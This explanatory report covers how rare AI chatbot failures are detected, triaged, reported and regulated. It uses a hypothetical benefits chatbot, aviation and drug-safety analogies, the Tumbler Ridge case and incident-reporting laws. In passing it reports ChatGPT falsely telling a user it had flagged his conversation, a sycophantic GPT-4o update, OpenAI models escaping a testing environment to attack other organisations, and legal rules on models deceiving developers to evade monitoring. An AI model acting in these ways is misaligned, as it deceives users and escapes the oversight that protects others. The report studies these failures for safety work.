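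Anthropic now calls its Clio system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company announced a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the system, and an audit in which outside testers failed to identify any users. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, used a local copy of Clio to show that systems of this kind can still leak private details. They favour formal privacy guarantees, which a system called Urania provides. Such guarantees generally limit how much one person's data can change the results, so they also make it harder to detect something that happened to only one person.

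Clustering is therefore most useful as a source of ideas for monitors. If a cluster shows that many claimants ask about payments during a hospital stay, the city can write a classifier for that topic and check individual answers, including the rare wrong ones.

### Reports and appeals

User reports can reveal harm that the conversation doesn't show, such as a missed deadline. But they cover only failures that people notice, connect with the chatbot and bother to report. People who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain, as the ratings of Claude's conversations showed. Organised campaigns can also produce hundreds of reports about one answer.

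A rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails. The city may learn more by asking advice centres and appeal panels, which meet people after they have been harmed.

Reports can help estimate what a monitor misses. If complaints lead the city to 20 real failures, and the monitor had flagged 15 of them, the monitor seems to catch about 75%. This estimate is fair only if complaints and the monitor's alarms are independent. Obvious failures are probably more likely to trigger both, so the true figure is likely lower.

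Appeals can reveal the opposite mistake, where a system blocks someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose it blocks 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 60 of them win. The share of people it wrongly blocked could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because nobody has examined the 900 who didn't appeal. People who appeal may be more likely to be innocent, but they may also be more persistent, or better at writing in the language of the appeal form. Reviewing a random sample of the other 900 would allow a much better estimate.

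### What to do when an alarm goes off

The right response depends on what caused the alarm. If the user has left out an important fact, the chatbot can ask for it. For example, the amount of rent support may depend on whether a claimant lives alone. Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, but asking doesn't help if the user can't answer or if the model is confidently wrong.

A chatbot can also abstain, or decline to answer. This works best for requests outside the service's subject, which language models are fairly good at recognising. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), Claude recognised 85.6% of such requests, compared with 58.1% for a smaller classifier trained for the task. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that language models had more difficulty when the list of permitted subjects was long, and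 that shortening the list helped.

A simpler fallback is often better than no answer. The city's chatbot could link to the official page on appeal deadlines, or use the benefits calculator instead of working out an amount itself. The page and the calculator are less flexible than a language model, but they are easier to check and to update when a rule changes.

Handing the conversation to a person makes sense when the stakes are high and the person has the knowledge and time to help. It is not always safer, since a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past the school bus in Austin. A claimant with a deadline that night may also be worse off waiting in a queue than getting a link to the appeal form.

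### The edge alignment proposal

Bao and colleagues propose a way to choose among such responses for requests they call "edge" cases. They match each kind of case with ways to detect it and respond to it.

| Kind of case | Possible sign | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives conflict | Separate scores for helpfulness and safety point in different directions | Enforce hard limits first, then make the remaining trade-off visible |
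| People with a legitimate stake disagree | Different groups rate the same answer differently | Present several positions, or apply the standards of the particular setting |
| Important information is missing | Repeated answers differ in meaning, or a fact that matters for safety is absent | Ask, abstain or pass the case on |

In the proposal's example, a hospital compliance officer asks for a quick briefing to the board about a contractor's spreadsheet that may have leaked. It isn't clear whether the leak has been confirmed or whether the officer may see the data. The need for speed also conflicts with patients' privacy, and the board, the patients and the contractor have different interests. Under the proposal, the model first applies the privacy and legal limits, then asks about the leak and the officer's authority. It takes the different interests into account and provides a briefing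 template without personal data, or directs the officer to someone who can decide.

Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented prompts. Of the 364 responses, 13.7% handled the case as the proposal recommends, and 27.2% did so at least partly. They present the pilot as a demonstration, not an estimate of how models perform in general. The results suggest that current models seldom follow the recommended process unprompted. The pilot did not test whether following it would reduce harm, or how reliably a monitor could find these cases in ordinary traffic.

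One objection is that the methods already exist. Bao and colleagues reply that these methods fail when used separately. In the hospital example, a method that balances speed against privacy can't determine whether the person is allowed to see the data. Another objection is that outside rules and human oversight, not the model, should settle hard cases. Bao and colleagues accept that models shouldn't become moral authorities, but argue that people often won't get involved unless the model detects that a case is contested. That seems right, though a model that is confidently wrong about a case won't detect that it is contested.

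### The cost of refusing unusual users

In Bao and colleagues' other example, a legitimate security expert wants code to analyse a vulnerability. If the model refuses, it may stop the expert from fixing the problem. Asking whether the person is authorised is better than refusing at once, but an attacker can give the same answer. The model may still be able to help with the parts that are useful mainly for defence, such as how to repair the fault, and leave the rest to a service that checks who its customers are.

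Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the precision of the alarm and on what a mistake costs. If P is the precision, B the harm that the response prevents in a real case and C its cost to a user who did nothing wrong, responding is worthwhile when

P × B > (1 − P) × C

If B is $500 and the precision is 0.9%, the expected benefit per alarm is about $4.50. That justifies asking a question that costs a legitimate user 10 cents' worth of time, but not a refusal that costs the user $20. At a precision of 47%, the expected benefit is about $237, which justifies the refusal too. Even if a monitor raises many false alarms, its alarms can therefore still justify asking a question or sending a case for review.

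A low average false alarm rate can hide a serious burden on a few people, since the same unusual users may trigger one every time they write. If 200 of the million messages were harmless and in Swahili, and a monitor blocked 98.4% of them, the overall false alarm rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, but the service would hardly work for people who write in Swahili. A developer has to measure false alarms separately for such groups, and needs reviewers who can read the messages to confirm that they are harmless.

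## How organisations and regulators handle rare failures

An alarm or complaint reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. In two of the most serious cases of 2026, OpenAI had received a warning months before the harm occurred.

### One complaint, from arrival to repair

Suppose a claimant complains to the city about its benefits chatbot. The chatbot told him he had two months to appeal, so he appealed after six weeks, but the limit had recently dropped to one month and the panel rejected his appeal. He may now lose his home. The city has to take his complaint through seven steps (the details are invented):

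1. Intake: a clerk realises that the complaint concerns the chatbot, and saves the conversation and the model version before the system deletes them.
2. Severity rating: the clerk rates the complaint by the worst outcome it could plausibly lead to, which here is the loss of a home.
3. Owner: a manager gives the case to one named person, who has the authority to switch off part of the service.
4. Containment: that afternoon, the owner makes the chatbot answer every question about deadlines with a link to the official page.
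5. Root cause: the team finds that the chatbot was reading an old leaflet, and that it was nobody's job to tell the team when a rule changed.
6. Regression test: the team writes 40 questions about deadlines, to run before every release and after every rule change. It checks that the faulty version fails them, since otherwise the test would not have caught the problem.
7. Restoring service: someone who did not make the repair reviews the results and decides whether the chatbot may answer these questions again.

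The owner should also search old conversations for other people who got the wrong deadline. If there are 140 of them and 30 still have time to appeal, contacting those 30 may prevent more harm than repairing the chatbot does.

A company's process for receiving complaints can fail before anyone there reads them. In long conversations, ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a user named Brooks. It repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI, which was false, according to an analysis by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler described in Fortune (2025). Brooks also tried to report his experience to the company himself, without success. Adler advised OpenAI to staff its support teams with people trained to handle such reports, according to Futurism.

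Even with better monitors, organisations still need a good way for people to report incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They suggest that a first report should ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, and should let the reporter mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Follow-up reports can then add the technical detail.

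An investigation can also stop too early. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced the fault to changes in its reward signals. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying it had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while" without making it an explicit part of its hands-on testing. Repairing the reward signals would fix that update, but the company could also catch sycophancy in later updates by testing for it.

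Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The companies may do more in private, but a user who finds a dangerous failure needs to know where to report it.

### Why ranking by frequency buries severe failures

A team with more complaints than time will be tempted to start with the most common ones. The city's list might look like this:

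| Problem | Reports last month | Average harm per report | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 900 | $2 | $1,800 |
| Link to a page that no longer exists | 400 | $1 | $400 |
| Old appeal deadline | 3 | $15,000 | $45,000 |

The appeal deadline accounts for 0.2% of the reports and 95% of the harm, so a team that ranks by number of reports would deal with it last.

Ranking by total harm would solve this, but the team can't estimate the harm on the first day. Three reports could mean that 3 people were affected, or 300, and nobody knows yet whether the man will lose his home. A severity threshold lets the team act without an estimate, by putting any credible report of a death, a serious injury or the loss of a home at the top of the list, even if it is the only one. Staff then have to check all such reports quickly, including the mistaken ones, so the threshold should cover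 only a few kinds of harm. If half of all complaints met it, the team still wouldn't know which to check first.

Recording near misses gives the team more cases to learn from. Suppose that 1 wrong deadline in 50 leads to someone losing their home. If the city records only lost homes, it will have one case after about 50 wrong answers, but it could have dozens if it also records the wrong deadlines that an adviser caught in time. The Austin school district's list of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses was a near-miss record, since none of the cars had hit a child. However, near misses are a useful warning only if they have the same causes as the disasters. For example, the city could collect thousands of reports about opening hours without learning anything about appeals.

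In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. The city receives 500,000 questions a year. If it sent 10% of them to a new model for one month, the model would answer about 4,200. A fault that affects 1 question in 1,000 would appear about four times, but a fault that affects 1 in 50,000 would have an 8% chance of appearing. A staged release is therefore a poor test for the rarest faults, though it limits how many people they reach in the meantime.

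Staged release also works only if the developer measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI tried the sycophantic update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The full release then took two days, and the problem became clear two days after that. A slower release would have exposed fewer people only if someone had been checking the answers for flattery.

A stop rule specifies in advance which findings will halt a test or a release. Without one, staff have to argue for a halt while a deadline approaches. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about weak security around the company's models. The executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment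 and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A stop rule might not have prevented the attack, but it would have made it harder for executives to put the release date first.

The rule for shutting down the chatbot has to suit the number of conversations it handles. Suppose the city accepts one wrong deadline per 100,000 conversations. At 500,000 conversations a year, a rule that shuts down the whole chatbot after one wrong deadline has a 99% chance of being triggered within a year, even if the chatbot meets that standard. A more sensible rule would switch off only the affected topic after one severe case, and the whole service if the team can't find the cause or the same cause produces another case.

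### Hazards that nobody has reported yet

Complaints and near misses reveal only failures that have already happened. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for road vehicles that covers hazards like the one behind Uber's crash in Tempe, also deals with failures that haven't happened yet. It classifies driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

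| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk, and tests show that the car stops. | Engineers know that the car may drive into floodwater on fast roads. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered a runaway parade balloon, but the car would stop for one. | Nobody has considered a pedestrian thrown in from the next lane, and the car would drag her. |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, engineers can redesign the system or restrict where it operates, then test the result. To shrink the unknown area, they first have to find the hazards in it through analysis, simulation, long test drives and reports from the road. Finding a hazard moves it into the known area, but the risk falls only when someone changes the car or the way it is used.

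Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but operators can roughly estimate how often cars will meet one by counting the kinds of hazard seen exactly once, just as facts that appear once in a training set can be used to estimate what the text leaves out. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000,000 trips and encounters 60 kinds of hazard, 12 of them exactly once. The chance that the next trip will involve a new kind is about 12 in 1,000,000. This assumes that the roads and the software stay the same, and that staff recognise a hazard when they see one.

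Chatbot developers could use the same four categories, but their results would go out of date sooner. When a company replaces a model, every situation the old model handled safely becomes unknown again until someone tests the new one. A good set of regression tests makes retesting much faster, though it covers only the situations the company already knew about.

### What aviation and drug safety achieved

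David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argues that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and that the AI industry should rely on experts from fields like aviation and nuclear engineering. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries like these routinely collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

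US aviation set up a confidential reporting system after a preventable disaster. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. Since 1976, NASA has run the reporting system on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

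Flying in the US has become much safer since then. The FAA says the risk of death in commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and partly credits a joint programme with the industry to study accident and incident data. But new aircraft and new rules also contributed, so it is hard to say how much near-miss reports helped. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

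Reporting had a clear effect in at least one drug safety case. In 1998, US regulators licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In the trials, a dangerous folding of the bowel had affected 5 of 10,054 vaccinated babies and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated babies, a difference that could easily have been chance. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition after vaccination. The US public health agency, the CDC, advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the extra risk at roughly 1 in 10,000.

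Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is rare and distinctive and usually appeared within two weeks of a dose. The CDC also knew roughly how many doses doctors had given. Reporting works much less well when the harm is common for other reasons. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because a randomised trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug. Reports about chatbots and suicide have the same weakness, since many people who never use a chatbot have suicidal thoughts.

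Regulators can learn something from reports even without knowing how many people took a drug. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about a drug that mention a particular side effect, and b is the number of its other reports. The corresponding numbers for all other drugs together are c and d. If 20 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. A regulator could compare chatbots this way without their traffic figures, but every company would have to use the same categories. News coverage could also make the ratio jump, for example after a lawsuit about one company's chatbot.

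The comparison between AI and aviation or medicine fails in several places. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it and has good reason to want the cause fixed, but someone who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot may never find out. An engineer who does notice the error works for a company that could be sued over what they write down, so a promise of confidentiality may matter even more in AI. Every pill of a drug is meant to be the same, while developers change their AI models often and each business adds its own instructions and tools. Publishing a jailbreak also shows attackers what to type, a risk that doesn't arise when a pilot's near miss with a mountain is published.

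### Tumbler Ridge

Detection alone didn't prevent harm in the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, she described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged her account. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

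The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter (O'Leary, 2026) that the company's reviewers had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that it required before contacting the police. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when there is a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police.

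The ban did little to contain the risk, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, and O'Leary promised to strengthen it. A ban can also leave a company knowing less about a person, since it can no longer see what they write.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who decided not to contact the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 complaints filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says it is "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the original decision.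 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI has faced other cases like this one. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report that the company referred roughly 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. Investigators wanted to refer far more cases, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but did not report a teenager in Texas who acted out detailed school shootings with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of his school.

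As far as OpenAI's employees know, the Texan has not committed any violence, but that doesn't prove the company was right about him. Nor does the Tumbler Ridge shooting prove that everyone who writes such things is dangerous. To judge the threshold, someone would have to follow up many cases, including those OpenAI didn't refer.

### Privacy and false accusations

Telling the police about more users would probably prevent some attacks, but it would also expose many harmless people to police attention. Suppose reviewers confirm that 1,000 accounts a year contain detailed violent fantasies, and that two of those users will go on to attack someone. If the company refers the 20 accounts that look worst, it might include one of the two. If it refers all 1,000, it includes both but also sends the police to 998 people who would never have hurt anyone. These figures are invented, and the true share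 of future attackers could be much lower.

Referring a user to the police can cause harm. OpenAI has pointed to the distress that a young person and their family may feel when police arrive unannounced. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some may also stop disclosing violent thoughts, including people whom a good answer could have steered towards help.

A referral may not prevent an attack either. The Wall Street Journal reported that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. It is unclear whether seeing her conversations with ChatGPT would have changed how seriously they took the risk.

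Canadian ministers threatened to regulate if OpenAI didn't change its practices. The experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution over a new law. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) called for more openness from companies instead of more reports to the police, and *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) argued that Canada should include chatbots in its planned online harms law.

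Lowering the threshold for referring the most serious threats to the police seems justified, because even a small chance of a mass shooting can outweigh the distress of a mistaken police visit. The company should also have options between a ban and a call to the police, such as a review within a day by an outside specialist in threat assessment. It could publish how many accounts it flags, reviews and refers each year, which would let outsiders question the threshold without reading anyone's chats.

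A company that changes its referral criteria should also apply the new criteria to old cases. Osman (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it. This requires no new surveillance, because the company has already flagged the messages, and it could find another case that reviewers wrongly set aside.

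### What the law requires

Legal duties can influence what a company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The main laws on AI incidents would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about Van Rootselaar in June 2025. They deal mostly with harm that has already happened, and some cover only catastrophes.

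| Rule | When it applies | Deadline for a report | Does one rare, severe failure count? | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | With the duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the law lists the harm | No |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in a few extreme situations | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
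| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None | No duty to report | No duty to report |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing performance data. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, deciding who gets benefits and some medical devices. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify a method for analysing the data.

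Article 73 requires the same companies to report any "serious incident", meaning a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other harm. A single death must be reported, so the article can cover very rare failures, but companies don't have to report a failure that somebody catches before it causes such harm.

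The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until those dates, Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

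California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its internal numbers), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
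- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If a chatbot's answer led one person to take a fatal dose of a painkiller, California's law would not require the developer to report it, however clear the cause. Only the fourth category, which covers a certain kind of deception, can apply without any harm. If nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, the law would cover the attack only if it met the conditions for that category.

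New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. An earlier version covered incidents linked to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred.

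NIST's framework recommends that organisations monitor their systems, plan how to respond to incidents, tell the people affected and be ready to withdraw a system. It is voluntary and sets no deadlines or thresholds, so each organisation has to decide what counts as severe. It is still useful for the city, since the laws in the table probably don't cover its chatbot.

Few of the resulting reports will help outsiders study rare failures. Mengesha and colleagues found that neither the EU nor the two US states require authorities to publish the reports they receive. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI incidents.

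### How often incidents would trigger these duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database with legal and voluntary rules. They left out scams and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search news reports of the incidents for keywords that suggested whether an organisation had monitored its system, reported the incident or withdrawn the product.

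They found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of incidents, and no sign of a formal report in 82.9% of those they treated as covered by Article 73. These figures don't measure lawbreaking, because the articles had not taken effect for high-risk systems when the incidents occurred, and journalists may not mention a report even when a company files one. The figures also don't show what share of all 480 incidents Article 73 would cover. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applied to 219 of the 480 (46%), but for 92.2% of those, too little was public to judge whether the organisation had complied.

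The study also found that organisations detected only 24 of the incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators and courts exposed the others. The 5% figure probably understates how often organisations catch their own problems, because those they find and fix quietly seldom appear in the database.

Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents complied at least partly with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. But the software used the way an incident was detected as one of its signs of compliance, so an organisation that found the problem itself was likely to score well by definition. The gap is therefore weak evidence that monitoring improves compliance in other respects.

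Any such count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD defines incidents as events that caused actual harm. There is also no agreed rule for counting repeated failures. If the city's chatbot gave 140 people the wrong deadline, and three of them lost their appeals and one lost his home, a database could record one incident, three or 140.

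### Whether the harm is growing

Even with a fixed definition of an incident, the number of incidents can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and exposure independently in two periods. They call the trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall.

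They applied this to conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They measured harm by counting the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
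| Share with a harmful answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose while their share of all conversations fell, so the number alone is a poor measure of whether chatbots had become more dangerous. A developer could take the falling share as a sign that its safeguards were improving, but a crisis service would still have to prepare for more people who had received a bad answer.

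The estimates are shaky. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to other companies' chatbots and to both years. To estimate harm, they used failure rates from OpenAI's test of difficult conversations, which fell from 60% to 20% and then 8% as new models came out. Those rates don't represent average traffic, so the true number of harmful conversations could be far below 4 million. The direction of the trend is more reliable if the error was similar in both years.

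Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that the trend was mitigating and a 10% probability that it was escalating, with the remaining 32% unclassifiable. They couldn't classify the trend at all for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose how often they try.

Annual totals can also hide short episodes and small groups. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, so any harm it did would barely show in a figure for all of 2025. The estimates also don't separate teenagers from adults, although most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers. A company could track a group like this by publishing, for each month and model version, how many of the group's conversations concerned self-harm and how many answers in a random sample were harmful.
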